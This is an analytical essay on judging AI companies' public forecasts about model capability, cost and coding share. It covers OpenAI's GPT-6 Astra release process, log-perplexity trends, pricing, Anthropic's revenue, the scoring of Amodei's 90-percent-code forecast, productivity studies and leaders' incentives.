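# How far to trust AI companies' forecasts of capability and cost, and how to judge capability from what they build

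## How outsiders learn what AI systems can do and cost

Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies have used them to build chatbots, coding assistants and agents, which are programs that use tools such as a web browser to do jobs with many steps. Only a few companies train frontier models, which are among the most capable models at a given date. They do most of this work in private, but their leaders often talk publicly about what the next model will do and how cheap it will be. Everyone else has to judge the models' capabilities and costs from those statements, from the products, and from whatever the companies publish voluntarily or because the law requires it.

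A model's capability is what it can do when someone prompts it well and gives it suitable tools, whether or not any product offers that ability. This can differ a lot from what customers experience. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, its chief executive called the model's capability extraordinary but admitted that the company had work to do on making it pleasant to use. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the model solves extremely hard problems, but he found it bad at working out what the user wanted and reported mostly negative feedback. Only his judgment about hard problems concerns capability, so his criticisms don't contradict it.

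### The speakers

Seven people make most of the statements that matter. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI and Jakub Pachocki is its chief scientist. OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions and charges programmers by usage for access to its models through an API, which lets one program call another. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which he founded with Jack Clark and others. It sells the Claude models, mainly to businesses and software developers. Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, whose Gemini models Google sells to developers and builds into its own products. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising and puts its models into its social apps. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX and also known as SpaceXAI, sells the chatbot Grok.

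AI companies make public claims as direct competitors, often within days of one another's launches. Euronews' *OpenAI, Meta and xAI unleash flurry of new AI models this week* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI all released models in one week of July 2026.

### One model from training to sale

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and has published more than usual about how it got there.

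The first stage is pretraining. The developer runs a huge body of text and code through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well. (A token is the unit models read and write in, roughly three quarters of an English word.) The developer then uses other methods to draw out what the model has latently learned, chiefly reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model grades them, and training strengthens whatever the model did in the attempts that went well. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as Rob Wiblin explains in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2026, and is one reason models have improved so fast at coding.

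During pretraining the company watches one number above all. Pachocki, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, identifies it as log-perplexity, measured on text that the model has not trained on:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(each token, given the tokens before it)

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a more recent model about 0.76. If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token rose from 37 to 40 to 47 percent.

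OpenAI released its series of figures only in November 2026, more than two months after Astra went on sale. AI companies normally treat such figures as closely guarded trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because the test text is OpenAI's internal code. At the launch, OpenAI did give reporters an indication of scale, saying that Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the specialized chips on which models train) at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

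A falling log-perplexity is good evidence that a model is improving, but it is a poor guide to which abilities are improving. Pachocki concedes that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which value. So the company has to test for them, and much of the testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before, based on tests from the preceding few days, that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model reaches that level if, with no human intervening, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a high-level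 goal.

This disclosure came quickly, four weeks before release, but without scores. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported them on 1 September and concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model must turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI did not trust that result, because material about those flaws might have been in the training data. It built a new set of 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August. On this set, Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with far fewer tokens, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Human experts then had it attack a hardened browser, and it built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying machine.

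OpenAI obtained these benchmark scores with the access it grants to approved security workers, while ordinary customers get a more restricted configuration. The scores are therefore much weaker evidence of what a subscriber can get Astra to do than of what Astra is capable of.

Between testing a model and selling it, the company uses the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, says that Astra models had to pass an alignment test (a check on whether a model keeps to its instructions and limits) and then go through a period of restricted use before they became more widely available to staff as coding agents. Internal use shows the company how the model behaves on real work over weeks, where it fails, and how much labour it saves. The public learned of the arrangement afterwards and was not given dates. The release lag is the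 period when a company has a model that nobody else can use. During this period, company leaders may be talking about things they have seen but their listeners have not.

OpenAI released Astra in steps. On 1 September it said Astra was coming soon but declined to give a time frame, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later a limited set of organizations had access, with paying ChatGPT customers and API developers to follow "in the coming days". Access lets outsiders run their own tests, which is the largest single change in what they know. They also get the benchmark results the company chooses to publish, which may later be corrected. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the earlier runs wrongly.

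Even then, companies leave much undisclosed. OpenAI did not disclose the previous generation's number of parameters (the adjustable internal numbers usually counted to measure a model's size), architecture, training data or methods, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Astra's system card offers little about the model's data beyond stating that they were diverse and that OpenAI filtered them.

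The price becomes public last. A list price is the price a developer publishes per million tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for developers lists $10 for input (the text a customer sends) and $50 for output (the text the model writes). A 75,000-word book is about 100,000 tokens, so Astra can read it for about $1. A 3,000-word summary is about 4,000 tokens, or 20 cents. But the reasoning a model writes before it answers is also billed as output, so 20,000 tokens of reasoning would raise the cost of the summary to $1.20. Customers pay half the standard rate if they can wait for a response and double if they need it faster.

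AI prices change quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra launched on 17 November at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, eight days after Anthropic cut its own top model from $10 and $50 to the same prices. The match suggests that list prices follow rivals' prices as well as costs. Astra costs more per token than Sol, which had cost $5 and $30, but OpenAI argued at the launch that Astra would cost less per task because it needs fewer tokens and fewer retries. Counting only output tokens, and assuming equal success rates, that is true only if Astra uses less than 75 percent of the tokens Sol would.

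Outsiders can only estimate what it costs a company to produce a token. Wiblin cites data that put Anthropic's gross margin on running its models at over 70 percent in May 2026, up from 38 percent a year earlier, but he adds that people dispute which costs to count.

### Revenue, and what rests on the statements

AI companies usually describe their sales as annualized revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, this is far more than it has yet earned in any year. Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2026 was $47 billion. Its later filing with the US securities regulator, as summarized in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter, 47 percent above the second, and $33.24 billion for the first nine months. These figures imply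 revenue of roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second. The May figure therefore matched the second-quarter pace (four times $11.5 billion is $46 billion), but actual revenue for the first half of the year was about $16 billion.

Anthropic filed those numbers to sell shares to the public, and the sale shows how much money now depends on expectations. It raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which is about 27 times its revenue for the nine months. Across the industry, Wiblin puts spending on data centres and equipment at perhaps $600 billion in 2026, and estimates that the data centres must bring in about as much every year to give investors a good return. Companies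 sign such contracts because of what they believe future models will do, not because of present sales. Tom Barfield's *Startups and academics clash* (2025), written for the news agency AFP, reported that leaders' predictions help to justify the spending.

Governments also depend on AI companies for information. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on log-perplexity and other measures, that none of them will cross until they can monitor their models better. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70. A legislator who wrote such a limit into law would be relying on a forecast from one of the companies the law would bind, and on a quantity that outsiders cannot currently measure.

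Individuals also use forecasts to decide what to study or where to work. Wiblin's employer, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, publishes estimates of when advanced AI will arrive because its advice depends on them. Career choices also influence forecasts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are probably more likely to join the companies pursuing them.

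### The pace in 2025 and 2026

The recent past is also a reason for caution about heavily discounting all of this, which a reader who knows technology mainly through its broken promises may want to do.

In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they were a decade from working properly. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Wiblin, who tells the story, credits the change largely to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and says it surprised him too.

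One expert's change of mind is weak evidence, but measurements support it. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimates the length of software task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. According to Wiblin, that length doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled about every four months since. By July 2026 the best models had reached the top of METR's scale, often completing tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. These tasks are tidy and well specified, however, and Wiblin found that models still struggled when people put them in charge of a real shop or café.

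In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as "High" in cybersecurity, one level below "Critical". Less than seven months later, on 1 September, it declared Astra "Critical".

Log-perplexity began to fall faster in the same year. In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. The second line covers only a few months of one company's models on that company's own code, so its exact slope deserves little weight. Pachocki attributes the faster decline mostly to long-running research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to AI systems doing some of the research.

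It is still unclear how far the trend will go. By March 2025 Amodei had said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine at least as capable as a human, could come as early as 2026. Barfield contrasted this with a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which more than three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that his company had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. How much should an outsider believe AI company leaders when they make a forecast or announce that one has come true? And how much could an outsider work out from prices, speeds, chips, releases, hiring and test scores, without taking anyone's word for it?

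## What makes a company statement a checkable forecast

An outsider who wants to know how far to believe AI company leaders about the future first has to separate their forecasts, which events can prove wrong, from statements that only sound like forecasts. Otherwise, a critic could find many failures by counting hopes as forecasts, and an admirer could overlook every failure by treating failed forecasts as hopes.

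### Forecasts and statements that sound like them

A forecast is a claim about what will happen. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wrote that AI was producing nearly all of the company's code. He thought "most of the industry will see similar stats in the coming months" (Nolan, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, 2026).

People often aim for more than they expect to achieve, so a goal is not a forecast. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that the company was "doing everything we can to make Anthropic's revenue grow 20 or 30x a year". In the same interview, he guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026 from its recent pace of ten times a year. Only the guess is a forecast, and it would be correct if revenue grew eightfold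 in 2026, even though that growth would fall short of the goal.

Plans and promises concern what the speaker will do. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 essay about AI systems taking over AI research, contains a plan ("we will organize conversations" with policymakers, researchers and others) and a promise about those conversations ("We'll publish what comes out of it"). A company can reasonably change a plan when circumstances change, but listeners can hold it to a promise. Both are largely within the company's power, so failing to carry out either is evidence about its reliability but little evidence about its foresight.

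A scenario describes one way things might go, without claiming that they will. In the essay, Anthropic writes that "we can imagine at least three future scenarios" and describes a stall, a period of compounding efficiency gains under human direction, and AI systems that build their own successors. But it also says that a stall seems unlikely to it and that the evidence points towards compounding gains. Those judgments are forecasts, though they have no dates or numbers.

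Statements about what could happen are the hardest to check. Anthropic writes that if the present trend holds, in 2027 "AI systems could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks." The statement is useful for showing where the trend leads, but it can't be proved wrong. If no system can do such tasks by the end of 2027, the trend will not have held, and it will still be true that they could have been possible had the trend continued.

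A reader can't tell a forecast from a promise by the verb alone. "We expect" usually introduces a forecast, as when Anthropic compares the quality of Claude's code with that of its engineers' code and says, "We expect it to be better within the year." But a reader might also take the phrase for a promise. The essay says that if other leading developers verifiably stopped or slowed down, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". This is Anthropic's prediction of its own behaviour, and it leaves the company freer than "we will" would have.

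### The parts of a checkable forecast

A checkable forecast specifies an event, a date, a probability and resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true.

Cherny's remark falls short on every count. "Similar stats" might mean similar to the "pretty much 100%" he claimed for Anthropic, or to the 70 to 90 percent that a company spokesperson gave Nolan. "The coming months" has no end date, and he added that some companies would take longer than others. Sceptics can be equally vague. In March 2025 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, disputed Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90 percent of code, saying "I think the number is going to be more like 20-30%" (Fore, 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*). Fore reports no date for Krishna's figure, so it could be right for 2025 and badly wrong for 2027.

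Leaders often leave out the probability, which makes a missed forecast hard to interpret. Someone who gives 60 percent to each of ten events should expect four of them not to happen. With enough such forecasts, a reader can measure calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the forecasts come true. Leaders can give probabilities, as Dario Amodei did in a March 2025 talk, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He put his confidence in a broad forecast, that AI would match Nobel Prize winners within a few years, at "70 or 80 percent".

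Good resolution criteria specify what to count, over what period, and whose count decides. The best example in this section is a goal described in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed the engineers and asked them to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The email specified the measure as merged pull requests per engineer per month. (A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review, and merging adds it to the shared code.) This goal is easier to check than most forecasts by AI companies, but it doesn't show how likely the officer thought success was.

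### Amodei's 90 percent

Amodei made his forecast about code in the same March 2025 talk. He said AI was making more progress in programming than almost anywhere else. He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He said people would still have to specify what the software should do and make the overall design decisions.

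The talk was on 10 March 2025, so the three to six months ended between 10 June and 10 September. The first part of the statement is a forecast with a date. The second part only describes a possibility, but not everyone treated it that way. Fore quoted the "may" correctly, but the photo caption reported Amodei as saying that in a year AI *will* write all code.

The larger difficulty is that Amodei did not say whether "the code" meant the world's code, his company's or his customers', so the percentage has no defined total. Journalists interpreted it differently. Fore wrote of 90 percent of all the code produced. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* took him to mean 90 percent of the code that developers had previously written themselves, which is a claim about replacing old work and does not cover any new code that AI might add.

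| What "the code" might mean | Had AI reached 90 percent by September 2025? |
|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | No, by a wide margin |
| All lines merged at Anthropic | Probably not: about 50 percent, on an informed outsider's estimate |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that someone runs once | Possibly, but nobody has published a count |
| The code of some teams at Anthropic | Yes |
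| The coding work that people used to do by hand | Unknown, because nobody measured it |

Several weak measures of AI's share of all code agree. In September 2025 The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast, and it gave an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40 percent of all code and 20 to 25 percent of the code put into actual use. A chatbot's reading of surveys deserves little weight by itself, but *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar figure by a much better method. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize AI-generated functions (self-contained blocks of code) and ran it on more than 30 million sets of changes on GitHub, the site where most programmers share their work. They estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of Python functions in the United States.

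Company figures from the period are in the same range. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI had written "maybe 20%, 30%" of the code in the company's repositories. A few months earlier, Google's Sundar Pichai had put his company's share at more than 25 percent. Fore describes that as a share of Google's new code and ITPro as a share of its internal source code, which could be very different amounts. If a company with 100 million lines of code adds 10 million in a year, and AI writes a quarter of those, AI has written 25 percent of the new code and about 2 percent of the total.

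Outsiders still can't check such shares directly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories belonging to 224 organizations that work on AI and found signs of AI authorship in 17 percent of pull requests by the end of the period studied. That figure is a minimum, because a programmer can copy an answer from a chatbot without leaving a trace.

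For Anthropic itself, the argument is about which lines of code to count. In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. In a later conversation with Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, he mentioned that some people thought his forecast was wrong, and said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of its customers. Benioff asked whether the model was now writing 90 percent of all Anthropic's code. Amodei answered that it was "on many teams", but not uniformly. Several news articles reported only the stronger claim.

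Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an AI safety organization, examined these remarks that autumn in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. He concluded that AI had written about 90 percent of merged lines on a minority of teams, and that the average across the company was more like 50 percent. He thought the share would probably be closer to 90 than to 50 if it also included every script that had been of any use. He relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees and had no published count, so his 50 percent is an informed estimate, and he gave no margin of error.

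Greenblatt also wrote down his rule for which code counted, which Amodei had not done. He counted code of a kind that Anthropic's employees write or might have written, as measured by what they merge. He left out code that models produce in the course of their own training, and probably also scripts that nobody merges. New work counted even if nobody would have bothered with it before AI made it easy. The rule is sensible, and fairly generous because it applies the forecast to Anthropic alone, but he had to write it after the deadline. Amodei could have made the forecast checkable in March by saying, for example, that he saw a 65 percent chance that Claude would write at least 90 percent of the lines Anthropic merged into its production code in the 30 days to 10 September 2025, and that Anthropic would publish the count and its method.

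Anthropic eventually reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a footnote, the company explains that its leaders had been quoting 90 percent or more because their estimates included scripts and experimental code. It also calls the 80 percent figure conservative, because the system that attributes lines to Claude misses some and because the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically. So by May 2026 the forecast may have come true for merged lines, up to eight months late, or the share may still have been a few points short. Amodei had meanwhile made a milder claim, telling Patel, "That happened, at least at some places."

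### Scoring a forecast

Calling the forecast a miss treats it like any other miss, whether Amodei had been 55 or 99 percent sure. A scoring rule takes account of his confidence. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever then happened:

score = log₂(probability given to the actual outcome)

The score is measured in bits. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability of 100 percent scores 0, and one who gave it 50 percent scores −1. The score falls without limit as that probability approaches zero.

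Amodei gave no probability, so Greenblatt reconstructed one. If someone says "three to six months", the middle of their expectations is perhaps four and a half months, and they probably think there is about a 65 percent chance that the event will happen within six. Compare a sceptic who had given it 20 percent, a figure chosen here only for illustration. On the reading in which the forecast failed, Amodei had given 35 percent to what happened and the sceptic 80 percent:

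Amodei: log₂(0.35) ≈ −1.51

sceptic: log₂(0.80) ≈ −0.32

sceptic's gain: log₂(0.80/0.35) ≈ 1.2 bits

Greenblatt had expected the forecast to fail but had not put a number on it. He guessed that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei. To win exactly 1 bit, he would have had to give the forecast a 30 percent chance of coming true (0.70 is twice 0.35), so his guess implies a probability slightly below that.

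A gain of 1.2 bits is modest. It corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.35, or about 2.3, so the failure was 2.3 times as probable on the sceptic's view as on Amodei's. A reader who had trusted the two equally should now favour the sceptic by 2.3 to 1, or about 70 percent to 30. That is some reason to discount Amodei's next forecast about coding, but far too little to ignore it. Ten independent results of this size would be much stronger evidence, because the ratios multiply to almost 4,000 to 1.

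The choice of whose code to count changes the score more than the failure did. If "the code" meant the code of some teams at Anthropic, the forecast succeeded, and Amodei gains log₂(0.65/0.20), about 1.7 bits, on the sceptic. The two readings differ by 2.9 bits, and nothing he said in March rules out either.

Under the logarithmic score, forecasters also do best, on average, by stating what they believe. Suppose a leader privately thinks an event is 65 percent likely. Saying so gives an expected score of −0.93. Announcing 95 percent to impress an audience gives −1.56, because the extra confidence gains only about 0.5 bits if the event happens and loses 2.8 if it does not. A leader who gives no number at all avoids this penalty.

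Amodei's 2025 remark that AI "may" be writing essentially all code within twelve months is hard to score, because listeners could reasonably have taken "may" to mean a 50% chance or a 10% chance. Anthropic's published figures do not show AI writing essentially all of even the company's own code by March 2026. If the forecast is counted as a miss, its logarithmic penalty is 1 bit at 50% but only 0.15 bits at 10%.

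### From share of code to output

Amodei told Patel that having AI write 90 percent of lines of code is "a very weak criterion". He complained that people had taken him to mean that companies would need 90 percent fewer engineers, and he listed the stages between the two: AI writes all the lines, then does most of the other tasks in software engineering, then all of them. He expected engineers to find higher-level work for a time even after that.

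The share of code written by AI can mislead, partly because the total amount of code grows. A commenter on *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* objected that "the denominator isn't fixed." Suppose a team writes 100 lines a day by hand, then gets an AI tool that produces tests, charts and small utilities with little effort. The team now writes 90 lines by hand and the tool adds 810. AI is writing 90 percent of the code but has taken over only 10 percent of the old work. The 800 additional lines may well be useful, but the team hadn't thought them worth writing by hand.

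The other reason is that engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code. Let s be the share of working time that goes on coding, and let AI make coding k times as fast. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If coding takes 40 percent of an engineer's time (an illustrative figure) and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job goes 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6 times, as fast. Even if coding became instantaneous, the job would go only 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times, as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic cites it in its essay and says that human review of code has already become a new bottleneck at the company. But the limit depends on the share of the job that AI speeds up. If AI also takes over testing, planning and review, that share rises, and at 75 percent the limit is 4 times.

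A study by He and colleagues examined a company where AI did come to write most of the code and engineers could use AI tools without limits. It followed 802 of the company's developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from near zero to about 90 percent. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times the baseline. The company had reached its goal in the tenth month.

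AI need not have caused all of that rise, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI, at April 2026 levels of use, multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. They also found few signs that engineers were just trying to hit the target. Pull requests got larger, whereas splitting work to raise the count would have made them smaller, and longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

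The estimate is still uncertain, partly because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Two alternative methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted found increases of roughly 14 and 18 percent, neither significant at the 5 percent level. Those methods probably understate an effect that grows with use, however. The company was also an unusually favourable setting, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry. In addition, the number of pull requests doesn't measure the value of the work. The load on each human reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The rate at which engineers reversed merged changes did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, but that rate would miss many problems that take longer to appear.

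In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effect through to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers using GitHub records and Microsoft's data on who used which tools. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared how the two changed. The results below are for developers who had adopted every generation of tool, up to agents that work unattended.

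| Weekly output after adoption | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose 180 percent, while releases rose 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work still needed at each stage after coding. The pattern fits a model in which AI output is a poor substitute for that work, so most of the extra code waits for people to do it.

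They also counted new apps in four online stores, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The additional apps may be poor, or users may take time to find good ones, but it is impossible to tell which from these data.

This study also has limits. The developers chose to adopt the tools, and matching removes only some of the resulting bias. The GitHub data cover public projects and miss most of the software that businesses write for themselves. The figure for releases comes from the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting AI. Everyone in the sample who adopted agents started in 2025, so the study provides little evidence about people who began with the stronger models of 2026.

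The gap between AI's share of code and the increase in output was even wider with an earlier generation of tools. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), the record for Daniotti and colleagues' dataset, reports that AI wrote 29 percent of Python functions and that programmers' quarterly code contributions rose by an estimated 3.6 percent.

Patel asked Amodei where the renaissance of software was if AI made programmers so productive. Some signs of one have appeared since. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) found that after coding agents arrived in February 2025, growth in new packages jumped to 23 percent in the main public library of Python code and 123 percent in its Rust counterpart. It cautions that these counts do not establish how much usable software people gained, or that agents caused the rise.

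Anthropic's figures for how much AI speeds up its work vary widely, depending on what they measure. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company says is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In March 2026, it asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have with no AI. The median answer was about 4 times, and Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. By Amdahl's law, a gain of 4 times would require AI to have taken over work that used to fill at least three quarters of their time, which is a much bigger claim than saying it writes most of the code. In early 2026, when Anthropic put Claude's share of its code at 70 to 90 percent, Amodei estimated that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15 to 20 percent,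 compared with about 5 percent six months before.

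## What company leaders know, and what they gain by saying it

Anthropic bases its estimates of its own speed-up on records and surveys that outsiders can't inspect, and it was preparing to sell shares when it published the largest estimate. People who debate whether to believe such statements usually focus on one of these facts and neglect the other.

The argument for deferring to company leaders has three premises:

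1. Leaders have seen unreleased models and internal trends that outsiders haven't.
2. What they have seen tells them a good deal about the events they forecast.
3. They say what they believe.

So outsiders should move most of the way towards the leaders' forecasts. The argument for discounting them also has three:

1. Leaders raise money, recruit staff and lobby governments on the strength of claims about what AI will soon do.
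2. People who gain from a claim tend to overstate it.
3. Overstating it costs them little.

So outsiders should discount the forecasts. All six premises could be true together. If they are, the useful question is how much information the forecasts still contain despite the bias.

### How far ahead insiders can see

Company leaders see models before the public does. This gives them a large advantage in judging a model that already exists, but the advantage shrinks quickly for later models. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra's hacking ability four weeks before the release, and only after testing the model, because log-perplexity is a poor guide to which abilities will appear. For a model that nobody has begun to train, leaders know their own plans, budgets and research results, which is more than outsiders know but much less than they would learn from testing the model.

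Insiders can even miss what has already happened. In early November 2026 Anthropic amended its S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on the amendment, the company disclosed that it had been slow to notice some large increases in the speed of its own research, and that it might again notice such increases only afterwards. It also based a forecast on internal measurements and its expectations for its next generation of models. This suggests that insiders have useful private knowledge about one generation ahead. Amodei's forecast about code covered only the next three to six months and, even when applied to Anthropic alone, may have come true up to eight months late.

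### Sincerity and self-selection

Critics have long accused Amodei of saying things he doesn't believe. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported in November 2025 that some people in Silicon Valley thought he exaggerated AI's risks to help his business. He answered that his concerns were genuine and that "we're calling it as best we can". There is some evidence for him. He was giving the same warnings more than a year before the share sale, and Anthropic's huge commitments to buy computing would be reckless if its leaders privately expected progress to stall. (Much of the money at risk belongs to investors, however.)

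A sincere forecaster can still be badly overconfident. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked chief financial officers for ranges they were 80 percent sure would contain the next year's stock market return. The actual return fell inside the range only 36 percent of the time. The officers had little to gain by misleading the researchers, so correcting for dishonesty would not have fixed their forecasts.

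Self-selection can also make people inside a company agree, even if they have no private information. Suppose AI researchers' estimates of the chance of AGI within five years are spread evenly from 10 to 90 percent, and everyone above 60 percent joins a frontier company while everyone else stays out. The average estimate will be 75 percent inside the companies and 35 percent outside them, even though everyone has read the same papers and answers honestly. An outsider who hears a thousand employees agree should therefore give their agreement far less weight than a thousand independent estimates.

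Ó hÉigeartaigh describes one such filter: people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join these companies. The State of AI, a commentary site, describes another. It argues that Anthropic deliberately recruits people who take extinction risk seriously, so that some of them will occasionally act on that concern in public. A company that applies both filters will have staff who expect AI to be unusually powerful and unusually dangerous. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though they may still be right.

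### Incentives in both directions

A company selling shares clearly has an incentive to make large claims about capability, but timing alone shows little about motive. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, which asked the world to keep open the option of a pause. The Miami Herald remarked that this sequence complicates a clean reading of the essay. A cynic can say that a product too powerful to develop at full speed is an attractive investment, but investors might equally have worried that governments would accept the request.

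Companies also have incentives to make weaker claims. A company that calls its model dangerous gives legislators a reason to restrict it, although an established company may welcome rules that it helped to write. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) argued that the big AI companies' regulatory proposals amount to self-regulation.

Forecasts of job losses can please investors and anger the public. Amodei told CBS News that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Investors may take this as an estimate of the market for Claude, while voters may see a threat to their jobs. A leader who cared only about public opinion would say something milder, and several leaders do talk mainly about new kinds of work.

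Legal liability also discourages frightening statements, at least outside a securities filing. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. In such a suit, a chief executive's public warnings are obvious evidence of what he knew.

Leaders gain from making some claims, but it is doubtful that they gain from others. A leader who tells investors that the next model will be far better clearly has an incentive to exaggerate. When he tells the public that the next model may be dangerous, it is much harder to tell whether he has an incentive to overstate or understate the danger, so an outsider who discounts both claims by the same amount will make mistakes.

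### Cheap talk

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled how much a biased expert can communicate to a listener who knows about the bias. The expert knows the truth and can say anything without penalty, and the listener decides what to believe.

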